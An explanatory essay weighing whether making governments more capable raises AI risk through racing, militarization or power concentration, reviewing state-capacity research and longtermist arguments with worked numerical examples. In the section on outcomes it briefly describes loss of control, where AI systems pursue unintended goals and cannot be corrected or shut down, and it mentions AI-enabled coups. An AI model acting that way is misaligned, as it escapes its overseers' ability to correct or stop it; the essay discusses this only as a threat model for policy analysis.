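# Whether more capable states increase AI risk through racing, militarization or power concentration

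## What state capacity is, and three ways it could raise AI risk

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its plans, whatever they are. It includes the ability to tax, administer, gather information and use force. Political scientists use the concept to help explain why some countries grow rich, avoid civil war or keep their democracies. People who worry about advanced AI use it too, because governments will have to regulate the technology, and more capable governments may do that better. But governments also fund AI, arm themselves with it and compete over it. If a funder could make every government 10% better at carrying out its plans, without influencing what the plans are, would the risk from advanced AI fall or rise?

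The doubt behind that question is called the dual-use objection. The objection is that general gains in state competence help states pursue harmful aims as well as good ones, so nobody can rely on such gains to make AI turn out well.

### Capacity, size, democracy and aims

A state can be capable without being big. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, the political scientists Hanson and Sigman (2021) adopt Francis Fukuyama's distinction between a state's scope, meaning how much it tries to do, and its strength within that scope. Fukuyama's example is the United States, which attempts relatively little but is very good at making and enforcing laws where it does act. Hanson and Sigman also try not to mistake a political choice for a lack of ability, since a government that runs no public health service may be unable to run one or may not want to.

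Their definition of state capacity names four functions: protecting against external threats, keeping internal order, providing the administration and basic infrastructure an economy needs, and raising revenue. It doesn't require elections or good policies. For example, a reliable census helps a government both plan vaccinations and find the members of a minority.

Much of this thinking goes back to the sociologist Michael Mann. Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, pointed out that people call a state powerful in two quite different senses. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. Mann's illustration is a Red Queen who can have anyone's head cut off on a whim, provided the person is at hand.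 Out of her sight, her subjects are fairly safe. The modern democracies he described are the opposite case. Their leaders cannot kill or expropriate opponents, yet the state taxes income at source, holds a mass of information on everybody and can enforce its will almost anywhere within the day. Crossing the two kinds of power gives four types of state:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
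|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: Assyria, Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

Infrastructural power has grown over the very long run, while despotic power has risen and fallen with no trend. Mann suspected that despotism reduces a state's reach somewhat, since neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to strengthen governments. But Mann added that states with more infrastructural power, including democracies, make more binding rules and are more likely to hold despotic power over individuals and marginal groups.

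Mann also denied that any technique of power belongs to states by nature. Writing began as bookkeeping in Mesopotamian temple storehouses and later spread to traders and village priests, whom the old empires could not control. Techniques also spread from firms to states. The Soviet state's methods of surveillance and accounting resembled those that Western firms had pioneered. Private companies have built most frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), and Mann's account gives little reason to expect it to stay with them.

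### Measuring capacity

Hanson and Sigman divide capacity into three dimensions. Extractive capacity is the ability to raise revenue. Coercive capacity is the ability to defend borders, keep order and enforce the law. Administrative capacity covers making policy, delivering services and regulating commerce. Since nobody can observe any of these directly, the two researchers gathered 21 indicators for the years 1960 to 2015, from tax receipts to the frequency of censuses, and estimated the hidden quantity behind them. Their model is

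$$x_{kit} = c_k + \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{kj}\, y_{jit} + \varepsilon_k$$

where $x$ is the score of country $i$ on indicator $k$ in year $t$, $y$ is the country's hidden level on dimension $j$, $\lambda$ is how strongly the indicator responds to that dimension, $c$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is error. They ran it with one, two and three dimensions. Only the version with a single dimension settled reliably on an answer. In the data, states that tax well also tend to administer well and to control their territory, so a funder should not count on finding many governments that are strong in one respect and feeble in the others. The result does not establish that raising one dimension in a given country will raise the rest. It also leaves open whether narrower abilities, such as inspecting a laboratory, come bundled with the ability to fight.

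The index correlates most closely with the quality of official statistics (0.83) and of the bureaucracy (0.81), and also strongly with military spending per head (0.70). It correlates much less with the number of soldiers per inhabitant (0.26) and hardly at all with the number of police officers (0.03), since weakness can itself lead a state to employ many soldiers and police.

Hanson and Sigman take Singapore's rank on their state capacity index as a sign that the index measures something other than democracy. One party has governed Singapore since 1959, and the country ranked among the top 25 in 2015. The countries whose scores rose most between 1975 and 2015 included Rwanda and Uganda, neither of them a liberal democracy, as well as Bolivia, which returned to elected government in 1982.

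The separation is imperfect, though, because some of the 21 indicators are expert ratings of how impartially officials and courts apply the law, and these correlate with the overall score at around 0.8. An efficient but arbitrary regime will therefore score below its actual capacity, and where the index correlates with a good outcome, fair administration may explain part of the correlation. According to Our World in Data's *State Capacity Index* (2023), the series also ends in 2015, before any of the AI systems now in dispute existed.

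"10% better" also has no literal meaning on this scale, which runs from about −2.3 to 3 and has no natural zero. A postal experiment gives some idea of what one point means in practice. Economists sent ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries to see how many would come back and how quickly. Hanson and Sigman found that, among countries of equal income, one extra point of capacity (roughly one standard deviation) was associated with a return rate about 21 percentage points higher and with letters coming back about 69 days sooner.

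### From capacity to harm

Racing means developing or deploying AI faster, and with less care, because a rival might get there first. A state that taxes well and can direct its industry can pay for chips and power stations, issue the permits they need, and make its companies follow a national plan. A rival government sees this and speeds up, which gives each side a reason to skip the tests that would have caught a dangerous system.

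Some evidence supports the links in this chain. Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, compared the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore and concluded that the more sharply a country's leaders perceive a contest over AI, the more they invest in the state's ability to extract resources, coerce, deliver services and gather information. Wang adds that this new capacity sharpens the sense of rivalry, creating a feedback loop. The dual-use objection depends on this feedback loop, which is the weaker part of the argument because it rests on theory rather than case studies. Wang also chose four countries that had all built up their capacity, so the study includes no state that felt the pressure but didn't build capacity.

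*Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* (McBride, 2025) advises governments to invest in the civil service. McBride argues that commentators talk about chips, energy and talent but forget that only a strong bureaucracy can carry out a project such as doubling a country's power generation. If he is right, that investment also makes a country a stronger competitor.

Militarization is the growing role of armed forces and weapons in how AI is funded, built and deployed. A capable state can buy AI weapons in quantity, train soldiers to use them and connect them to its command systems, whereas a weak state would waste the money. Its neighbours arm in response, and commanders on both sides face pressure to let machines make decisions faster than people can check them, which leaves less time to back out of a crisis.

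The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that early modern rulers built tax systems and administrations largely to fight wars, and the paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *An index for state capacity* (2022) finds that a history of warfare predicts a country's state capacity. This evidence helps explain how capable states arose, but it doesn't show whether extra capacity makes a present-day state more warlike.

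Power concentration is a shift of control over political, military or economic decisions to a small group that others can no longer check. Rulers have always depended on large numbers of people who could refuse to cooperate, such as soldiers, clerks, tax collectors and workers able to strike. AI that does their work removes this check, and in a state that keeps good records and can enforce its decisions widely, whoever controls the government controls nearly everything. Power could shift suddenly through an AI-enabled coup, in which a group seizes power using AI to do work that once needed many people's cooperation. The essay *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* predicts concentration even without a coup, arguing that human labour will soon become worthless once AI can do everything people do, and that the advantage will then go to whoever can spend the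 most on computing power.

The outcomes at stake are loss of control over AI, war between great powers, and lasting dictatorship. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and nobody can correct them or shut them down. Developers who rush are more likely to let this happen. A great-power war could go nuclear. Until now, dictatorships have been limited by the dictator's death and by what the police failed to detect. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that AI-driven surveillance and life extension might let a dictator stay in power for a very long time. The three chains can also interact. A government that expects to lose a race might attack before it does, and a government at war can more easily suspend the checks on its own power.

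### Why longtermists bet on competent institutions

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is among the key moral priorities of our time. But longtermists cannot foresee most of what will happen. In *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead (2013) distinguished preparing for a specific challenge from raising humanity's general capacity to meet whatever comes. A general improvement helps less in any one scenario, but it helps in many of them.

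Improving institutions looked broadly useful. Whittlestone (2017), in *Improving institutional decision-making*, a profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that our institutions resemble the ones that failed in the two world wars, while the worst cases they now have to prevent are several orders of magnitude larger. The launch notice, 80,000 Hours' *New problem profile*, added that better institutions would help even with problems nobody has noticed yet. This cause focuses on decisions, which overlaps with state capacity but is not quite the same thing. When Moss, Clayton and Green set out to organise the field, they included the expectation that the institution will fully implement a decision among the things that make it good.

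Schmidt and Barrett make the argument most carefully. Institutions are large. The United States federal budget for 2022, for example, was roughly $6 trillion. Their effects are broad, because a good institution is what Schmidt and Barrett call an all-purpose good, useful against pandemics, international crises and climate change. Institutions also last, because each one constrains what can replace it, and new technology may make them even larger and more durable.

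But Schmidt and Barrett use "good institution" to mean one with sound collective reasoning, low corruption and the means to provide public goods. This requires more than capacity, so an argument for good institutions does not apply to capacity alone. The current version of the profile, 80,000 Hours' *Improving decision making in key institutions*, comes closer to arguing for capacity alone. It suggests working in intelligence and defence ministries, among other places, and says reformers may overcome resistance by showing officials that the new techniques serve objectives they already care about. It considers the objections that the work may be hard, less neglected than it looks, or less useful than tackling a problem directly, but not that an institution's objectives may be harmful.

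The Iraq war, the opening example in the 2017 launch notice, shows why they might belong there. Intelligence analysts judged it "highly probable" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and policymakers took this to mean near-certainty. Better habits with probabilities would have helped prevent that misunderstanding. The notice also mentions another account, in which the government decided to invade first and the intelligence followed the decision. If that account is true, better forecasting might have changed little, and better execution would have served the invasion. The Effective Institutions Project, a group that works on the same cause, warns that improvements could benefit an institution and harm the world in this way.

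AI makes the problem worse because a state can regulate advanced AI, buy it, develop it and fight with it at the same time. Epidemics and floods come from outside the state, so a more competent state is nearly always welcome in dealing with them. There is no record of how capable states behave with a technology like advanced AI, and 80,000 Hours lists estimating the probability of unprecedented events among its field's unsolved problems. Longtermists value institutions because they last, but that durability can also be dangerous. If AI allows whoever holds power to keep it permanently, a competent government with bad aims may never face the defeat or succession crisis that ended earlier ones.

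Longtermists still favor making decision-makers more capable. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, for example, recommends using AI to improve humanity's decisions and empowering "responsible actors". The word "responsible" implies that empowering other actors could increase risk, which is part of the objection.

### Three positions

Some writers would keep strengthening governments across the board. They think weak governments are the greater danger, because a government that cannot hire engineers, inspect a data centre or verify a treaty cannot restrain an AI company or make a credible deal with a rival. They expect the funder's 10% to lower the risk.

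Others reply that competence makes a state better at pursuing whatever aims it already has. They criticize value-neutral improvement, which makes institutions better at reaching their aims without choosing institutions based on those aims or trying to change them. They think whether this helps depends on who receives it, so a funder should look at a government's aims before its competence.

Some people consider "capacity" too broad a term here. They distinguish the capacity for restraint, such as testing, inspection, courts and legislative oversight, from the capacity to build arsenals and watch citizens, and they ask whether society's power to check the state is growing along with the state. On this view, a funder could do much harm by strengthening an intelligence agency and much good by strengthening the committee that oversees it.

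## The view that capable states make advanced AI safer

The case for strengthening governments is largely about timing. An agency that can test an AI model or inspect a data centre takes years to build, and governments may get much less warning than that. If they wait for proof of danger, they will have to act with whatever staff, laws and information they have.

### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the fullest recent version of this argument. The two work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group. They want governments to hold off on restrictive rules for now and meanwhile build the ability to regulate well. They start from four assumptions:

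1. AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did ("transformative AI") could really arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. Governments will inevitably exercise some oversight over a technology that matters this much to national security.
4. The institutions needed to govern it take years to build, so society cannot wait until the technology exists.

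Winter and Bullock leave the first assumption for others to defend. Their argument relies heavily on the third. If governments are going to intervene anyway, the choice is between competent and incompetent intervention, and even someone who distrusts regulators has a reason to want good ones. They give the example of nuclear technology, where one can believe that regulators stifled nuclear power and still not want private citizens to buy warheads. A government that realises late that AI needs rules may impose harsh ones in a panic, or clumsy ones that hurt the industry and protect nobody.

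Uncertainty counts against writing detailed rules today. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home audio taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. Such laws are also hard to get rid of. But waiting has its own problem, because institutions are bad at reading fast trends. The International Energy Agency spent more than a decade predicting that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year. Recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible laws all take years, so a government that begins once the danger is unmistakable will probably begin too late. Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should build the capacity now and decide later how to use it. (The fourth assumption also has an awkward side. If transformative AI is only two or three years away, some of this capacity will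 come too late even if governments start today.)

Winter and Bullock claim that their proposed measures would barely hinder innovation. One is a reporting rule like the one the Biden administration proposed, which would have required companies building the most advanced systems to tell the government the results of their safety tests and how they protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

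Their list also includes audits, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security at AI companies, and faster hiring of specialists at higher pay. They also want agencies rather than legislatures to define which models a law covers. A California bill, which the governor vetoed, applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained the base for a leading model in a final run that apparently cost less than $6 million.

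What makes the proposal "radical" is the budget. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost unlimited money and effort on such measures, because even a 5% chance of improving the most important transition in history would justify the expense. It helps to write the calculation out. Suppose a measure has probability $p$ of doing good of size $B$, probability $q$ of doing harm of size $H$, and a price of $C$. Its expected value is

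$$pB - qH - C$$

They assume $B$ is so large that $C$ hardly matters even when $p$ is 0.05. They warn against counterproductive measures but expect $qH$ to be small for the ones they recommend, because these mostly involve collecting information and hiring people. The dual-use objection concerns $qH$. If $H$ could be a war or a lasting dictatorship, it may be as large as $B$, and a small $C$ would then not be enough to justify the measures.

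Winter and Bullock admit that new capacity might tempt regulators to use it too early and that they cannot promise otherwise. Bullock (2026) repeats this in a shorter article. They answer that elected officials should supervise the agencies, and that deliberately crippling regulators is a poor way to prevent overregulation. Bullock adds that companies may come to prefer a capable regulator, because a government without the expertise to write narrow rules may resort to blunt ones if the public suddenly demands action on AI.

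Another objection is that flexible agencies weaken democracy, since they can change rules faster than a legislature can and sometimes without public comment. Winter and Bullock accept the tension but reply that unpreparedness leads to something less democratic. They point to the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicts that the US government will react late and take over AI development in a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. They argue that a prepared government would have other options, and that if Aschenbrenner turns out to be right, the project will go better with a government that has good information and qualified people. This is meant to show that their strategy works in many futures, but it also means that the same capacity would help a state race.

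### Falling behind the companies

A government that doesn't use AI may struggle to supervise the companies that make it. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argued that the US federal government was adopting AI more slowly than the private sector and would probably fall further behind. Private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. Agencies had old computer systems, slow purchasing rules and staff who gained little by trying something new, whereas companies had early access to the best models and faced competition. Vaintrob pointed out that if AI improves faster and faster, even a constant delay of, say, two years means a growing gap between what companies and agencies can do.

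The gap matters for safety because the company knows far more about its model than the regulator does. When a company reports that a model passed its tests, officials have to take its word unless they have the tools to repeat the tests and staff who understand them. The government also buys from these companies. Without its own experts, it cannot easily compare products or oversee its suppliers, and the suppliers gain influence over their regulators. Vaintrob warned that AI companies might end up effectively regulating themselves, which would make the release of uncontrollable models more likely.

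The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors the companies choose. "Entirely" is too strong, since the British government's institute tests frontier models before release and shares results with its American counterpart, as Winter and Bullock mention. Britain built this ability with roughly ten times the funding the American institute gets, which supports the view that money and staff matter.

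Vaintrob's other main argument is that slow adoption today leads to rushed adoption later. The pressure to automate government work keeps building while agencies hold back. Then something goes visibly wrong, or a new administration makes AI a priority, and agencies have to catch up quickly. They skimp on security and testing, and they buy from outside because they have no time to develop their own systems. By then the AI systems are more capable, and so more dangerous to install without proper tests. There may also be fewer companies selling them, which weakens the government's bargaining position. An agency that had started earlier could have learned from mistakes made with weaker systems.

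Adoption has sped up since Vaintrob wrote. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses of AI across 41 agencies in 2025, 69% more than the year before. The agencies report these numbers themselves, and clearer instructions probably explain part of the rise. Expertise has not kept up. The government posted 318 technical job listings that mentioned AI in 2024, but from the start of 2025 it posted only 160 for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. More than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation lacked some of the required information about how agencies manage their risks. This doesn't prove that safeguards are missing, but rapid growth with few experts and incomplete records looks rather like the rush she feared.

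She also listed ways in which government adoption could backfire:

- People who control the government's AI systems could change what those systems do, perhaps in ways that are very hard to reverse, or use them to reach sensitive data.
- Agencies could put unreliable systems in charge of important work. Automated military processes, for example, might escalate a conflict.
- Other countries could take American adoption as a threat and speed up their own, and government spending could draw more investment into AI development, leaving less time to prepare for the most dangerous systems.

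The last item is the racing argument, which Vaintrob raises even though she favours adoption. Her response is that no single decision sets how fast the whole government adopts AI, so people should judge each measure separately. She prefers measures that help with both speed and safety, such as hiring technical staff, securing data systems and building the ability to test models. She also suggests preparing emergency teams of outside experts in case the government rushes to adopt AI anyway. She thinks such care can reduce the risks but not eliminate them. Her conclusion that a near-standstill in adoption is worse is a judgement, because she doesn't estimate the size of the benefits or the risks.

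Another difficulty is that a government able to regulate AI may not want to. Vaintrob grants that polarization, selfishness and poor judgement among leaders also matter, and that growing reliance on AI could weaken oversight of the companies that supply it. An agency that cannot do its work without a company's model will hesitate to restrict that company. Adopting AI could therefore make a government more able to regulate it but less willing to do so.

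### When small groups could destroy cities

Winter, Bullock and Vaintrob want governments that can respond to danger. A more drastic argument is that some technologies might destroy civilization unless governments can stop nearly every attempt to misuse them. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, asks readers to imagine that anyone could make an atomic bomb from a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. If bombs were easy to make, very few people willing to use them could ruin the world, and even one person in a million comes to about 8,000 people.

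Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are involved. People and states also have a wide range of motives, so that many act out of self-interest and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. By "devastation" Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable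 to be confident that it is false.

He considers several ways out that don't involve stronger states, and finds them inadequate as general solutions. Stopping all technological progress would itself be a catastrophe. Secrecy fails because other people rediscover the idea. The threat of punishment doesn't deter someone who is willing to die. Making people less destructive sounds better, but Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. The reason is that nobody knows how many such people a new technology would require. Suppose the number could be anything from one person up to everyone who now has the motive, with each power of ten equally likely. Halving the group removes only

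$$\log_{10} 2 \approx 0.3$$

of one power of ten. If the range covers three powers of ten, that is a tenth of the risk, and if it covers six, a twentieth.

The remaining options are preventive policing within states and effective governance among them. Policing can stop an individual from building a bomb at home, but it can't remove a state's incentive to use a weapon that gives a great advantage to whichever state strikes first. Only an authority above states, or a very robust agreement between them, can do that. Bostrom names AI among the technologies that might create such an incentive. In a note, he describes a developer leading the race to superintelligence who must choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing to a rival willing to take greater risks. A stronger government on one side would not solve that problem.

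Bostrom openly describes how intrusive preventive policing could be. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. He calculated that a government system of this kind could cover the whole world for about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

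Such a system would also have to exist before anyone knew it was necessary. A scientist might publish a result and a blogger might explain how to turn it into a weapon, leaving only hours or days to react. Bostrom suggests that states could build the system in advance and leave most of it unused. He admits that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later ruler would only need to switch it on. He hopes careful design could help, for instance by requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates. Like Vaintrob, he thinks calm preparation may be safer than a rush. In his view, a well-meant project in quiet times might prevent a cruder one in a crisis, and so lower the overall risk of totalitarianism. He doesn't show that it would, and a government in a crisis might well build the cruder system on top of the earlier one.

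Bostrom's argument favours the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority condemns and the ability to settle disputes that could end in devastation. It favours other kinds of state capacity only where they help with these. He notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on efficient taxation, conscription and propaganda. He thinks that without a reliable way to settle international disputes, stronger policing at home could as plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic conflict as lower it. He reaches no verdict on whether, all things considered, the world should move towards more surveillance and global governance.

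### What the view assumes about governments' aims

These arguments work only if governments mostly use new abilities to protect people. None of the writers thinks that every government does, and one way they deal with this is to limit which governments they advise. The Institute for Law & AI's announcement, *Radical Optionality* (2026), describes the aim as preserving democratic governments' ability to make good decisions. In the interview *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (2026), Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock discussed building channels for sharing information among liberal democracies. Vaintrob writes about the United States. The broadest version of this view would support a funder who made every government 10% more capable, but its most careful defenders have not argued for strengthening dictatorships. Bostrom is a partial exception. His remedy has to reach every state, whatever its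 form of government, because a single state without effective policing could be enough for a catastrophe.

Democracies can abuse power as well. Winter and Bullock consider the risk that a government uses its new capacity to entrench itself, remove democratic safeguards and punish its enemies. They find this worry convincing enough to leave wider emergency powers off their list, although much of the earlier writing on AI catastrophes had asked for them. Their example is the dispute between the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic. In their view, the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet a government might need the measures it took or threatened, such as shutting a company out of defence supply chains or forcing it to change a model, in a real emergency. Winter and Bullock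 say this problem has no solution. As a partial remedy, they propose that officials be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, and that the systems be tested for this.

The main defence of this view is that many measures make a government better at protecting its citizens without making it equally better at threatening them. This is quite convincing for model testing, because being good at discovering whether a model can help make a bioweapon seems to give an agency little power to oppress anyone. It is less convincing for hiring, because a government can move the engineers it recruits as testers to a weapons programme or an intelligence service. Hanson and Sigman found that countries with more administrative capacity tend to have more coercive capacity, which is another reason for caution, though it is weak evidence about abilities as narrow as testing a model.

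The appeal to elected oversight also has a weakness. Winter and Bullock want Congress and the White House to supervise the agencies, but in the Anthropic dispute the executive branch was itself accused of abuse. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the government's AI testing centre, a division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. If the White House is the problem, the plan has to rely on Congress, the courts and the public, but the public cannot check research the centre doesn't publish.

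The best remaining defence of this view assumes that governments will intervene in AI whether or not anyone prepares them. Someone who accepts this may want a government to be competent even if they doubt its motives, because ignorance and panic also do damage. This reasoning holds for a government that would cause harm by mistake, but not for one that would do so on purpose, because its incompetence helps protect its victims. Vaintrob acknowledges in a footnote that well-managed automation could enable persistent and very harmful government decisions, but treats the problem as beyond her article's scope.

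## The view that competence multiplies whatever aims a state has

Vaintrob had written about harmful aims four years earlier in *Disentangling "improving institutional decision-making"* (Lizka V, 2021), an essay on institutions of every kind, from charities to governments. She wrote it as an intern at the research group Rethink Priorities. She had been working on prediction markets and wanted a way to judge how much good they would do, but got confused about what the field of improving institutions was for. She warned readers that she had never worked in that field. The essay states the dual-use objection clearly, as one multiplication.

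### Vaintrob's formula

People in the field were using one name for two kinds of work. One is value-neutral improvement, such as developing forecasting methods for anyone to use. The other, which Vaintrob called value-oriented improvement, either helps only institutions whose aims are already good or tries to give institutions better aims. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales is an attempt to change aims, and 80,000 Hours lists the office among efforts to make governments take account of people who cannot vote yet.

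Value neutrality has real defenders. The Effective Institutions Project once proposed a definition of the field that included bringing decisions closer to the values of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others. Of the 43 people who gave feedback on the definition, a large majority disliked that part. Most often they worried that outsiders would find it suspicious, but several argued that reformers should serve an institution's own preferences. Vaintrob disagreed, and offered a rough formula to explain why:

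$$\text{benefit} = \text{value alignment} \times \text{decision quality} \times \text{other factors}$$

Value alignment is how closely an institution's actual aims match the general good, and it is negative if the aims are harmful. An institution can score well on alignment without being altruistic; for example, a company might pursue profit in ways that happen to benefit people. Decision quality is how well the institution makes and carries out decisions, judged by its own goals. Power is the most important of the other factors.

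Vaintrob drew this view as a rectangle on a graph, with alignment as its height and decision quality as its width. If the aims are bad, the rectangle lies below the axis and its area counts as harm. Greater competence widens the rectangle whether the aims are good or bad.

Decision quality can also be negative, meaning that an institution's decisions set back its own aims. Vaintrob imagined an animal charity so inept that its campaigns turn the public against animals. Giving it better priorities could do more damage by turning people against a more important cause. She guessed that such institutions are rare and don't last long. Among states, it is easier to find bad aims combined with self-defeating decisions. Hitler's declaration of war on the United States in 1941 helped ensure his defeat, and better advice would have helped him and harmed others.

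### A worked example

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two states have power of 10 and 8, and each has a decision quality of 0.5. The stronger state has mildly good aims, with an alignment of +0.3, and the weaker one has mildly bad aims, at −0.2. A reform then improves the decision quality of both by 20%.

| | Stronger state | Weaker state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 10 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 8 × (−0.2) × 0.5 = −0.8 | 0.7 |
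| After the reform | 1.8 | −0.96 | 0.84 |
| Before, if the stronger state's alignment is only +0.1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| After, if the stronger state's alignment is only +0.1 | 0.6 | −0.96 | −0.36 |

The same reform helps in one world and hurts in the other, because improving every state's competence by the same percentage enlarges the total by that percentage, whether the total is positive or negative. So a funder who makes every government 10% more competent is betting that governments, weighted by their power, already do more good than harm. In this example the bet depends on whether one state's alignment is 0.3 or 0.1, and nobody can measure aims that finely. Hanson and Sigman's index measures only capacity.

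A funder who can choose what to improve does better. Improving only the stronger state's competence raises the original total from 0.7 to 1.0. Moving the weaker state's alignment from −0.2 to −0.1, with competence unchanged, raises the original total to 1.1.

Assuming equal percentage gains is also generous, since a published method or a training course may help the least competent most. Suppose the weaker state starts with a decision quality of 0.2, so that the total is 1.5 − 0.32 = 1.18. A course then raises both states to 0.6. The total falls to 1.8 − 0.96 = 0.84, even though the world began in good shape and both governments became more competent.

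Vaintrob thought that the average institution might well have good aims, because people set up institutions to benefit somebody and rarely to hurt anyone. She sketched roughly 30% of institutions as having harmful aims, but agreed that this was probably too high after a reader guessed about 10%. Both figures are guesses about the number of harmful institutions, and a few very harmful ones could outweigh the rest. Her examples were industrial animal farming and some research that makes viruses more dangerous. The problem is worse with advanced AI, because only a handful of states can build or seize the most capable systems, and a funder can learn little about those few from the average aims of some 200 governments.

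### Benevolence, intelligence and power

Michael Aird and Justin Shovelain (2020), in *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power*, had reached a similar conclusion a year before Vaintrob. They wrote for the research group Convergence Analysis and applied their framework to any "actor", from one person to a government or all of humanity. They used three terms in somewhat unusual senses:

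- Benevolence is how well an actor's values fit the goal of improving the long-term future. A completely impartial altruist has the most. A typical person, who is partly selfish, comes lower, and terrorists, dictators and sadists are at the bottom.
- Intelligence is any intellectual ability or factual belief that helps the actor make and carry out plans that serve its values. It includes forecasting, general knowledge and the ability to coordinate with others.
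- Power is any other ability or resource that helps the actor carry out its plans, such as money, political office, persuasiveness or physical force.

More benevolence is almost always good. More intelligence is good only if the actor's benevolence is above some threshold, because below it the actor gets better at pursuing bad goals. More power is good only if the actor's combination of benevolence and intelligence is above a threshold, because well-meaning people with a bad plan also do more damage when they have more money or authority. Above these thresholds, a gain in one quality is worth more the higher the other two are. Below them, a gain in intelligence or power does more harm the more capable the actor already is, so the largest benefits and the largest dangers both come from the most powerful governments.

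Aird and Shovelain therefore ranked gains in power as the least reliably good of the three, behind gains in intelligence and then benevolence. Intelligence can change which plan an actor chooses, whereas power mostly helps it carry out the plan it has. They imagined a leader on an island who wants to take a group to a forest and avoid a pit of lava. If the leader has confused the two places, more food and stamina will only help the group reach the lava. In a footnote they made an exception for power that buys intelligence. For example, a foundation or a finance ministry can use its money to hire analysts.

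They didn't know where the thresholds lie but expected them to vary with the kind of help. An authoritarian government that is selfish rather than sadistic might safely learn more about which global problems matter most, but it would be dangerous to teach it more biotechnology.

In this framework, much of what political scientists call state capacity, including revenue and armed force, counts as power, while information gathering and parts of administration count as intelligence. A general increase in state capacity is therefore mostly the kind of gain that Aird and Shovelain trusted least. They also suggested that it may be bad, depending on the details, to give information about emerging technologies to "somewhat nationalistic or short-sighted policymakers". This is a very high standard, since that description fits many elected leaders in democracies. If it is the right standard, nobody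 should brief most legislators about AI, which is hard to accept because they will vote on AI budgets even if they are uninformed.

It is also unclear what "benevolence" means for an organisation. Aird and Shovelain noted that a company's goals may not be the main goals of any of its directors or employees. A commenter added that outside incentives may matter more than morality in large organisations, and proposed counting them as part of benevolence. Aird agreed, though he admitted that incentives didn't fit cleanly. This is a serious difficulty for states, because a government's incentives depend partly on what its rivals are doing.

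### Bad aims and bad interaction

Suppose two governments both want safe AI and a prosperous population. Each has an alignment of +0.3, power of 10 and a decision quality of 0.5, so by Vaintrob's formula they contribute 1.5 each, or 3.0 together. But each fears the other will get powerful AI first, so both cut their testing short. The formula leaves out the resulting harm because it calculates each state's contribution separately and then adds them.

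It would need an extra term for the damage that rivals do by competing. One simple version is

$$W = A_1Q_1P_1 + A_2Q_2P_2 - c\,(Q_1P_1)(Q_2P_2)$$

where $W$ is the total, $A$ is alignment, $Q$ is decision quality, $P$ is power, and $c$ is how destructive the rivalry is. If $c$ is 0.1, the rivalry costs 0.1 × 5 × 5 = 2.5 and the total is 0.5. Now make both governments 20% more competent. Their separate contributions rise to 3.6, but the cost of the rivalry also rises to 0.1 × 6 × 6 = 3.6, and the total drops to zero. Neither government had bad aims at any point.

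The added term is only an illustration. Nobody has measured $c$, and the damage may not grow this quickly (researchers use race models to try to establish when stronger competitors take more risks). More competent governments might also lower $c$ by negotiating better. Still, the example shows that competence can be unsafe even when both sides have good aims.

The dual-use objection has two forms. One is that competence helps governments with harmful aims achieve them. The other is that competence can make rivalry more destructive, even between governments with good aims.

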